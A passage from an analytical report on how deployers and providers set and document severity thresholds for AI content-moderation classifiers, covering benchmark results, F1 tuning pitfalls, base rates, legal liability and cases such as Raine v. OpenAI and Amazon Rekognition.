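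A provider can reasonably make medium the default threshold in every category, because this is simple and deployers can change it. But the evidence doesn't support treating medium as equally serious across categories, let alone across countries.

Even if the levels were equally serious, the best thresholds could differ because wrongful blocks do more harm in some categories than in others. Suppose a miss does 4 units of harm to a support forum for both hate and self-harm. Wrongly blocking a heated argument does 1 unit, while wrongly blocking someone who is asking for help does 4. The formula from the case for deployer choice then gives a best cutoff of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, for hate and 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, for self-harm.

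A provider would have to publish a direct comparison of its harm categories to show that "medium" is equally serious in all of them. It could show people pairs of messages, such as one graded medium for hate and one graded medium for self-harm, and ask which would do more harm if the product let it through. If the levels match, people should choose each category about half the time. If they choose self-harm in 80% of pairs, a medium grade is more serious for self-harm than for hate. The provider would need to repeat the test for every pair of categories in each of its main markets, and publish the messages or close descriptions of them.

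A provider would also need to publish how often the classifier misses harmful content and wrongly blocks acceptable content at each threshold, separately for each category and language, because levels that look equivalent could still give users very different protection. *MrGuard* (2025) uses a simple additional check for languages, the share of translated prompts that receive the same safety label as the English originals. A provider could report that share for each harm category at its default threshold.

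## Whether deployers can choose a threshold well

Being able to set the threshold helps a deployer only if it can tell a good setting from a bad one. The deployer needs a classifier that stays accurate when the threshold changes, and needs to know how many errors the classifier makes on the deployer's own messages at each setting. Researchers have tested how well classifiers perform at different levels of strictness, but hardly anyone has studied how deployers choose a threshold.

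### A test with three levels of strictness

Ding and colleagues built the FlexBench test set from public moderation datasets. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, each in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the items are benign, and the other four tiers are equal in size. What counts as harmful depends on the setting.

| Setting | Tiers the product should allow | Harmful items in each 2,000 |
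|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign | 1,000 (50%) |
| Moderate | Benign, low | 750 (37.5%) |
| Loose | Benign, low, moderate | 500 (25%) |

A language model proposed a tier for every item and gave its reasons. Five trained annotators then checked and corrected the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled any differences. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Annotators could check about 90 items an hour, compared with 25 when labelling from scratch, but that left only 40 seconds for each item. An annotator in a hurry may accept a suggested "moderate" when they would have chosen "high" on their own.

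The team tested existing classifiers with a separate cutoff for each setting, choosing the one that gave the highest F1 score on 400 other labelled items. For large general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8, the team wrote different instructions for each setting. The table shows F1 scores on prompts.

| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, tuned cutoffs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
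| BingoGuard, tuned levels | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Doubao-1.8, written instructions | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| FlexGuard, cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

To train FlexGuard, its own classifier, the team had a language model score thousands of examples from 0 to 100, using a rubric that gives each tier a band of 20 points. The team then rescaled the scores so that examples labeled safe in the source dataset fell between 0 and 40, and those labeled unsafe fell between 40 and 100. FlexGuard first learned to imitate the results, then was trained further with a reward for scoring close to the target.

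Most of FlexGuard's advantage seems to come from the severity scores. A model that the team trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, with cutoffs tuned in the same way, averaged 64.3 on prompts, against 81.8 for FlexGuard. This fits the BingoGuard finding that a model's confidence is a poor guide to severity.

FlexGuard's fixed cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 come from the rubric, so a deployer can use them without labelled data. They averaged 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on responses, only about 1.5 points below the tuned cutoffs in each case. In the moderate setting, they did slightly better than the tuned cutoffs.

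That result is encouraging, but FlexGuard had an advantage because its training scores and the test labels both came from five-tier rubrics by the same team. They may also have come from the same language model, since the paper gives the same agreement figures, 69.9% and 63.2%, for the labelling model in both cases. On public datasets with other people's yes-or-no labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, slightly behind BingoGuard's 84.4, and 88.3 on responses, slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard's 87.6. The fixed cutoffs may not work as well for a deployer whose policy doesn't match the FlexGuard tiers.

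Results on the same public datasets show how much a wrong choice can lower a classifier's score. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in loose mode and 63.8 in strict mode. On prompts from another dataset, Aegis2.0, strict mode scored higher, with 86.2 against 82.4.

### How much of the fall comes from the test

Ding and colleagues present Qwen3Guard's fall from 83.0 to 67.1 as evidence that it copes badly with a change in strictness. But the share of harmful items also halves between the strict and loose settings, and that lowers F1 even if the classifier is just as accurate. The formula is

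F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + wrongful blocks + misses)

Suppose a classifier always catches 83% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 17% of acceptable ones. In the strict setting, it catches 830 harmful items, misses 170 and wrongly blocks 170 acceptable ones, so its F1 is 1,660 / 2,000, or 83.0%. In the loose setting, it catches 415 harmful items, misses 85 and wrongly blocks 255 acceptable ones, so its F1 is 830 / 1,170, or 70.9%. F1 drops 12 points although neither error rate changes.

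Qwen3Guard's score fell 16 points, and on these figures the change in the mix of items could account for about three-quarters of that. The paper doesn't give Qwen3Guard's error rates, and other rates that also produce 83.0 would give a different answer. If it caught 95% of harmful items and wrongly blocked 34% of the rest, the change in the mix alone would lower its score to about 64, below its actual score.

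Comparisons between models in the same setting are safer because every model faces the same items. FlexGuard beat Qwen3Guard by 1 point in the strict setting and 11 in the loose one, so it probably handles the loose setting better. The size of one model's fall from strict to loose is much weaker evidence of how well it handles the loose setting.

### How tuning can choose to block everything

A filter that blocks every item misses no harmful ones, so it gets a respectable F1 even though it can't tell harmful from harmless. In the strict setting, it correctly blocks 1,000 items and wrongly blocks 1,000, for an F1 of 2,000 / 3,000, or 66.67%. In the moderate setting, it correctly blocks 750 and wrongly blocks 1,250, for an F1 of 1,500 / 2,750, or 54.55%. In the loose setting, its F1 is 40%.

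Some of the tuned classifiers in the paper have exactly those scores.

| Classifier and task | F1 before tuning | F1 after tuning | F1 for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3, strict prompts | 48.28 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| LlamaGuard3, strict responses | 59.35 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| WildGuard, strict responses | 66.67 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| WildGuard, moderate responses | 77.54 | 54.55 | 54.55 |

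One of the four exact matches, WildGuard's 66.67 on strict responses, could be a coincidence. WildGuard got that score even before tuning, when it can't have been blocking everything, because the same decisions scored 77.54 in the moderate setting. The other three matches are very unlikely to be chance. For LlamaGuard3, tuning appears to have raised the score on strict prompts by 18 points by choosing a cutoff that blocks every prompt.

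The last row is stranger because tuning made WildGuard 23 points worse. If the 400 validation items had resembled the test items, the old cutoff would have easily beaten the new one in validation. Perhaps the validation set had a different mix of tiers, or something went wrong in the tuning. Either way, the comparison makes WildGuard look worse than it is.

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a classifier that can't tell the two classes apart maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the target class is. F1 gives no credit for correctly letting harmless messages through, so a deployer that tunes for F1 can block all of them and still get a better score.

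They also proved that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should flag at 0.4, and one whose best is 0.4 should flag at 0.2. Under the cost rule from the case for deployer choice, a cutoff of 0.4 treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful block, and a cutoff of 0.2 treats it as four times as bad. A deployer that tunes for F1 therefore treats misses as worse only because its classifier is worse. Tuning for F1 also could never give the novelists' tool its best cutoff of 0.67, because half of an F1 score is never more than 0.5.

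Averaging F1 across categories can hide a bad threshold for one of them. Lipton and colleagues tuned a system for tagging biomedical papers to get the highest average F1 across thousands of subject terms. It did well overall but tagged more than a third of the test papers "Platypus". A moderation service tuned this way could look good on average while blocking nearly everything as an instance of one rare harm.

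Small samples add another difficulty, which Lipton and colleagues call a "winner's curse". If a deployer tries many cutoffs on a few hundred messages, the one that performs best may have done so by luck and will then do worse on new messages. A deployer should choose the cutoff with the lowest total loss from errors and check it on messages it didn't use to make the choice.

### When most flagged messages are harmless

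When harm is rare, most blocked messages can be harmless, as in the first section's example. This is easy to miss in testing because test sets usually contain far more harmful messages than a real product receives. Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 messages as harm becomes rarer.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
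|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of flags to be right depends on the deployer. The children's game deployer counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, so at 1% the 90 catches prevent as much harm as 1,800 wrongful blocks would do, far more than the 495 that occur. The office chatbot deployer counts a miss as only twice as bad. With no filter, the 100 misses would be as bad as 200 wrongful blocks. With this filter, the 10 remaining misses count as 20 and the wrongful blocks add 495, for a total of 515, so this deployer would be better off with no filter than with this cutoff.

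The invented rates of 90% and 5% are somewhat better than a good real result. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances between the two kinds of error on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, about 52% of flags would be correct if 10% of messages were harmful, and about 9% if 1% were.

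Classifiers can raise fewer false alarms on easy material. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a classifier called HERALD that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average across seven benchmarks. That average includes two benchmarks of coding and maths problems, on which it made no errors. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it wrongly flagged between 3% and 6%, depending on the language model it was built on. A clinic's notes about suicidal thoughts would be much harder to classify correctly.

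Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and an annotator wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 as harmful. That adds 99 false examples, so about half the messages labelled harmful are actually harmless, and a classifier that correctly lets them through appears to miss about half of the harmful messages. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports the opposite mistake in public benchmarks. Many of its classifier's apparent false alarms were prompts labelled safe that asked about lethal methods or described a planned theft.

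### How many messages a test needs

A filter that catches every harmful message in a deployer's test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If it misses a share m of harmful messages, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 5% and n at 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. So 60 catches in a row rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence. After n catches and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence level.

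Zine, Martinez and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning in *How Developers Configure LLM Inference*. They checked 60 results for each of three software tools so that they would probably see at least one mistake if 5% of the results were wrong.

If 1% of messages are harmful, a deployer has to read about 6,000 random messages to find 60 harmful ones. At the labelling speeds in the FlexBench project, this would take 240 hours from scratch, or 67 hours with a language model suggesting the labels. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% would take 300 harmful messages, or some 30,000 random ones. These figures are for a single category. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 texts per category, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If half of them are harmful and the filter catches all 25, it could still be missing about one in nine harmful messages.

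Reading only the flagged messages is quicker, but it can't reveal misses. In the 1% example above, the filter leaves 9,415 messages unflagged, and only 10 of them are harmful. A deployer could instead easily collect 60 harmful examples by writing them or taking them from a public dataset, but it would then be testing the filter on threats that somebody thought of rather than the ones its users send.

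Wrongful blocks are much easier to measure than missed threats because nearly all messages are harmless. By labelling 300 random messages, a deployer could estimate a wrongful block rate of 5% to within about two or three percentage points. Users also complain about wrongful blocks, while nobody may report a threat that got through. A deployer that relies on the easiest evidence to get will therefore know more about its wrongful blocks than about the threats it misses, and may loosen its filter too far.

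### Trying a threshold before relying on it

Several services let a deployer see what a threshold would do before it affects users. AWS recommends first running a new guardrail in detect mode, which blocks nothing. The deployer looks for errors, adjusts the filter strength and retests, then turns on blocking once it is satisfied with the results. Harmful content still gets through during the trial, so the deployer of a children's game would do better to test on old messages or keep its existing filter on.

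Moderation API, a smaller moderation company, offers a similar option called shadow flagging. Its settings page also shows how many recent items would be classified differently if the customer moved the threshold, though someone still has to read those items to find out whether the change is an improvement.

OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates precision (the share of flags that are right), recall (the share of harmful messages the filter catches) and F1, which combines the two. It can also show the precision at a given level of recall. A deployer needs this information to choose a threshold, but has to supply the labelled messages itself. Each check's labels are only "true" or "false", so a deployer with severity levels would first have to turn its policy into a yes-or-no question.

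The work isn't trivial for a small company. Dynamo AI, which sells guardrails, estimates in *How to Evaluate Guardrails* that evaluating five of them over four weeks takes 15 to 40 hours. Even if all 40 hours went on labelling, at 25 messages an hour, they would cover only 200 messages per guardrail, of which about two would be harmful at a 1% rate.

A deployer also has to repeat the test when the provider changes the classifier. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* warns that updates to the underlying models apply automatically and recommends continued testing. The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of labelled messages and run it through the filter every week. A sudden change in the scores would show that the filter has changed, even if the provider hasn't announced an update.

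Lee (2026) reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that Microsoft's filter had stopped blocking some Korean requests, including one for the latest technology news. The filter had previously rated these requests high for violence and now rated them low, though Lee's team at LG Electronics hadn't changed the settings. The new ratings look more sensible, but the team couldn't tell whether they were an improvement or a fault. In its published summary of the case, Microsoft mentions a recommended filter setting but doesn't say whether the classifier had changed.

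### What deployers do in practice

There appear to be no published figures on how many deployers change the default threshold, test in detect-only mode, or retest after an update. Providers could count the first two from their own records.

The nearest evidence concerns settings other than the blocking threshold. Zine and colleagues examined 5,398 public software projects that use language models and recorded which options the programmers had set. About 80% of the available options appeared in at most 10% of the projects that could have used them. Programmers typically set two to four options at a time, such as the model or the maximum response length.

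The study didn't measure whether most deployers also leave their moderation thresholds at the default. It looked for settings in Python code, where changes a company makes to its filters on a provider's website wouldn't appear. Keeping a default can also be sensible, for example when the default of medium suits an office chatbot.

campusGenAI, a platform that gives its users access to several companies' models, states that it uses Microsoft's default thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether to add their own rules after the moderation service flagged an image for violence with a score of only 0.35. The developer was happy to publish pictures of skulls or weapons and wanted fewer false alarms, but didn't know how to use the scores. These two cases don't show how common any practice is.

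Some deployers may follow a general security rule instead of testing. Trend Micro, a security company, publishes instructions for checking that every Amazon filter is set to at least medium strength. This check would catch a filter that someone had switched off by accident, but it would also flag a low setting that a deployer had chosen for good reason, such as in a tool for novelists.

### What providers could publish

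Defenders of deployer choice can reasonably reply that a deployer doesn't have to discover everything for itself, because the provider could measure the error rates once and publish them for every level. One company would then do a few hundred hours of labelling, instead of thousands of companies each doing the same.

The invented error rates from the first section illustrate how a deployer could use such figures. The low threshold missed 5% of harmful messages and wrongly blocked 13.3% of acceptable ones. The medium threshold missed 20% and wrongly blocked 3.3%, and the high threshold missed 50% and wrongly blocked 0.6%. With 10% of messages harmful, the low threshold was best for the children's game. If only 1% of the game's messages turn out to be harmful, its losses per 10,000 messages are as follows.

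| Threshold | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total loss, counting each miss as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1,320 | 1,420 |
| Medium | 20 | 330 | **730** |
| High | 50 | 55 | 1,055 |

The best threshold has moved from low to medium, although the classifier and the game's priorities are the same. The deployer needed only the provider's error rates, a view on how bad a miss is, and a rough estimate of how common harm is in its own product, which it could get by labelling about 1,000 random messages.

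Providers publish much less than this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one figure per category for its moderation model, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The figure, AUPRC, summarises how well the scores separate harmful from harmless text across all possible cutoffs. A deployer can tell from it that the threatening harassment score is relatively weak, but not how many threats would get through at a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8. OpenAI ran these tests on data available in September 2024.

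AWS says on one page that its image and text filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but in a blog post it refers to "up to 88% accuracy". These are different measures, since a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate on traffic that is 1% harmful. Neither statement gives the filter strength or the rate of wrongful blocks.

Microsoft says it doesn't give accuracy figures because accuracy depends on the customer's data. This is partly right. The share of flags that are correct changes with the amount of harm in a product, but a deployer can work out that share from the two error rates. The error rates also change with the kind of message. Microsoft warns that they may vary in languages outside the eight it tested, and *TRACE* found that guard models performed poorly on prompts disguised with a cipher or another encoding.

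A provider could solve much of this problem by publishing separate error rates for different kinds of text, such as game chat, fiction, medical notes and deliberate attempts at evasion. The psychiatric clinic would still need to check its own notes, but it could start from the provider's figures for medical text and label 300 notes, about 12 hours' work, to estimate how often the filter would wrongly block them.

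## Who answers for the result in law and in practice

When a deployer can move the threshold, somebody is usually still formally responsible for the harm, though supporters of fixed limits fear that nobody is. It is often much harder to find out who chose the threshold, when and why.

### What the contracts say

Contracts between providers and deployers put most of the responsibility on the deployer. Microsoft makes its customers responsible for ensuring that the applications they build on its OpenAI models follow its code of conduct. The code also covers Microsoft's separate classifier, and a deployer that lets its users create harm categories is supposed to tell them about the code and bind them to it.

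The other providers had similar terms as of 2025. Amazon made customers responsible for decisions and actions based on its AI services. OpenAI's business terms left customers to judge whether the output suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate. Google's terms for the Gemini API made developers responsible for how they used the model's output.

These terms bind only the companies that accept them. If a player receives a threat in a game, the studio's contract with Microsoft may determine which company ends up paying, but it can't take away any claim the player has against either company.

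Providers also monitor their customers. According to an undated post on Microsoft Tech Community, Microsoft's classifiers grade prompts and responses, while other software tracks how often a customer's traffic is harmful and how severe the harm is. Microsoft employees may then review the flagged material. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives it a chance to fix the problem, and can suspend its access.

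OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar system for companies that build on GPT-5. OpenAI sorts their requests by risk and emails a warning to any company that repeatedly sends high-risk ones. If the high-risk requests continue after a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to the model.

The deployer sets a threshold for individual messages, and the provider sets another for the deployer as a whole. This weakens a provider's claim that it only supplies scores, since it also has information about how its customers use the service. But the provider monitors for abuse, so it might never notice a children's game whose filter is a little too loose.

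### Laws that ask for accuracy but set no threshold

None of the main laws and codes that could apply to a content filter tells a company what severity level to block.

| Law or code | Whom it covers | What it requires | Does it cover ordinary content filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Accuracy figures, reasons for design choices, logs | Rarely |
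| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host users' content | Published accuracy and error rates | Yes, for users' posts |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation | Only in companion chatbots |
| UK codes on illegal content | Services that scan for known child abuse images | A reasoned balance between the two errors | No, only image matching |
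| US Section 230 | Online services | Nothing about thresholds | Yes, by shielding the service |

The AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" slightly differently from the rest of this discussion. A provider under the Act is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A bank that puts its name on a chatbot built with Gemini may therefore be the chatbot's provider, while Google is the provider of the model inside it.

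The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must document the main design choices and the reasons for them, and give accuracy figures in the instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An investigator with all these records could probably reconstruct how a harmful decision came about.

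Content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties don't apply to an ordinary filter. But if an employer bought a classifier meant for moderating chat and used its harassment scores to evaluate staff, the classifier would become a high-risk system and the employer would take on the provider's duties. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Choosing from the thresholds on offer would rarely count as a substantial modification, because under the Act that term covers only changes the original provider didn't plan for.

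The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so investigators can't yet rely on the records these rules will require.

The Digital Services Act already applies to ordinary moderation. A service that hosts users' posts must publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of its automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language, and small companies are generally exempt. A service that removes a post must also tell the user why, and whether it used automation. These duties fall on the deployer, even if someone else supplied the classifier. They fit a forum much better than a private chatbot conversation, which involves no other user's post.

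The Act doesn't define the error rate. A platform could count the removals it reverses after an appeal, since it already has that figure, but the resulting rate could be misleading. In the first section's example, the medium threshold blocks 80 harmful messages and 30 acceptable ones. If one in five wrongly blocked users appeals and wins, the service counts 6 errors in 110 blocks, or 5.5%. The high threshold blocks 50 harmful messages and 5 acceptable ones, so the service counts 1 error in 55, or 1.8%. The published error rate falls by two-thirds, while the number of harmful messages the service misses rises from 20 to 50.

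California's SB 243 covers a narrower group, operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Krishnan and colleagues note that since January 2026 these operators have had to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and refer users who express it to crisis services. Operators must report to the state each year from July 2027. The law excludes bots that a company uses only for customer service, so it would not cover the office chatbot or the clinic's transcription software.

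SB 243 doesn't say which methods count as evidence-based. OpenAI's scores separated the levels of risk poorly in the suicide-risk benchmark, so operators have reason not to assume that a general moderation score qualifies. An operator that uses one anyway would be wise to keep its own test results, because the law lets injured users sue and a court may ask what evidence the operator had.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, comes closest to asking for reasons for a threshold. Its 2024 codes recommend that certain services use software that looks for close matches to known child abuse images. A service should set that software to balance false alarms against misses, taking account of the risk of harm and how many flagged images turn out to be innocent. A similar approach would work for severity scores, but these recommendations cover only image matching.

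In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects an online service from civil claims over what its users post and over good-faith decisions to block objectionable material. A game studio that carelessly sets its harassment filter too loose is therefore probably not liable to the victim of another player's threat. Because of the statute, the fear that only the sender will answer for the threat is largely justified. The studio would have the same protection if Microsoft had set the threshold.

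It is much less clear whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about text its own AI writes. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that plaintiffs increasingly target design features that they argue the statute doesn't cover.

### A court that looked behind the score

A European credit case concerned a company that supplied a score and left the decision to its customer. A German bank refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked for more information about the score, SCHUFA replied that it only passed information to its clients, who made the decisions.

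In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would lack legal protection, because the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions and the bank might not have the information needed to explain the score.

The same gap exists in moderation, where a studio can't explain why Microsoft's classifier graded a message as medium severity. But the ruling applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Blocking one chat message almost certainly doesn't qualify, though permanently banning someone from a platform where they earn a living might.

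### What Raine v. OpenAI shows about scores

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI built the classifier and ran the product, so it was both provider and deployer, and it couldn't blame a customer's settings.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation system checked every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

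The lawyers describe these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but they don't explain alongside the figures how they obtained them. OpenAI offers a moderation model to the public, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it after Adam's death. Scores from the time would show what information OpenAI had, while later scores would show only what its technology could have detected.

If the figures are right, OpenAI would have had 23 chances to step in with a cutoff of 0.9 and 181 with a cutoff of 0.5. Neither cutoff would have caught the last image Adam sent, on the day he died, which showed preparations for suicide and scored 0%. (OpenAI's public model does check images for self-harm, so the zero doesn't simply mean that it skipped the category.) A rule that counted flags could have worked despite that miss. One that sent the conversations to a trained reviewer after ten flagged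 messages in a week would have been triggered by April at the latest.

A filter that cut off every teenager who mentioned suicide could leave some of them with nobody to talk to. The scores could instead have triggered a human review or a message to a parent.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It said it was "tuning those thresholds" but didn't give the old or new values. Lower thresholds can catch content that scores slightly too low, but they would do little to catch content that scores zero.

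The same post did explain one choice. OpenAI sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police, but it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Giving the reason lets people who disagree with the choice respond to it directly. In May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced updates for detecting risk that builds up over time.

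### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described risk factors that began several years before he used it.

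OpenAI also argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The company cited terms that barred users from asking for advice about self-harm. So a company that controls both the scores and the threshold can still blame the user.

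In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the family's account, but it doesn't directly explain why hundreds of flags led to no intervention, if the figures are right.

In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raine case. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*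 (2026).

A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In its filings, OpenAI calls it a "software-based service". If the court agrees, the families will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. If ChatGPT is a product, they can bring a strict liability claim over its design. Under one test in California law, once a family shows that a design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that never wrote down why it chose a threshold would struggle to prove this.

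The families' view has some precedent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review. That was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, so it didn't establish that the design was defective.

The 2026 rulings don't settle much either. In April a federal judge ruled on procedural grounds that a lawsuit over a murder-suicide could continue although relatives had also sued in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Eight state attorneys general brought their own cases in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

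### Many hands inside one company

The Raine complaint names three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and "John Doe Employees 1-10", whom the family can't yet identify. The lawyers accuse these employees of rushing the safety tests or giving suicide prevention a low priority. The same company controlled both the classifier and the threshold, but the family still couldn't tell who had made the decisions, so the problem of many hands can arise within a single company.

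The lawyers could date changes to OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should behave because OpenAI publishes dated versions. They allege that on May 8, 2024, the company replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to keep the conversation going and let users feel heard. On February 12, 2025, they say, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted books, which ChatGPT refuses outright. OpenAI has no such public history for the thresholds on its self-harm classifiers, so the lawyers could not date any changes to those.

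They also used published test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use the product. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died.

Some of the family's best evidence therefore came from OpenAI's own disclosures. A company that publishes its rules and error rates gives its opponents something to quote and may be easier to sue than a more secretive one, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to last. That is a good reason to require every competitor to publish the same figures.

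Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a similar problem about a different cutoff. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families sued OpenAI in April for not alerting the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The software did flag the danger, so the dispute is about the decision not to report it.

Further lawsuits allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode a recommendation from OpenAI's safety team to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of how it made the decision, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). A dated record of the recommendation, the final decision and who made it would help greatly to settle the disagreement.

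### Amazon, the police and the 80% default

The clearest public dispute over a default threshold concerned Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, leaving the confidence threshold at the default of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested, and a disproportionate share of the 28 were people of colour.

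Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. A spokeswoman said 80% was acceptable for photos of things like hot dogs and chairs, but police should use at least 95%. The next day an Amazon executive recommended 99%. He reported that Amazon had repeated the test with more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches at that threshold.

Amazon was right that the threshold made a large difference and that a test at 80% doesn't show what happens at 99%. But Amazon had chosen 80% as the default for a tool that compares faces, so the comparison with hot dogs was a poor defence. Any report of false matches should also give the share of true matches that a 99% threshold would miss.

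The ACLU's result also shows why a provider should explain what its error rate measures. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so the 28 false matches amount to about two per million comparisons, or one in 19 of the 535 people tested. A police force that searched a larger collection of photos at the same threshold would expect to wrongly match more people.

Amazon's reply assumed that police forces would follow its advice. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. Officers saw the top five candidates, however weak the matches were. If someone had been wrongly identified, Amazon could have said that it recommended a 99% threshold, and the sheriff could have said that trained officers made the final judgement.

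This case illustrates the gap that critics of movable thresholds describe. Amazon had recommended a threshold but had no way to make customers follow it, and the customer had no threshold to account for. In June 2020 Amazon went from recommending a setting to imposing a fixed limit when it banned police from using the service for a year. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021.

### Records that make a choice traceable

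Outsiders could trace only some of the decisions in these disputes. The ACLU could test Amazon's default threshold because it was public, and the Raines' lawyers could date the changes to OpenAI's rules. But no outsider could find a record of why the sheriff used no threshold, or of who at OpenAI decided what should happen after a self-harm flag.

A deployer can keep a useful record on half a page. This invented example is for the children's game and uses the error rates from the first section.

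| Entry | What the studio writes |
|---|---|
| Setting | Harassment filter changed from medium to low on March 4 |
| Owner | Head of player safety |
| Reason | Most players are under 13, so one miss counts as 20 wrongful blocks |
| Evidence | At low, missed 5 of 100 harmful messages and blocked 40 of 300 acceptable ones |
| Classifier | Name and version, or the date of the test if the provider gives no version |
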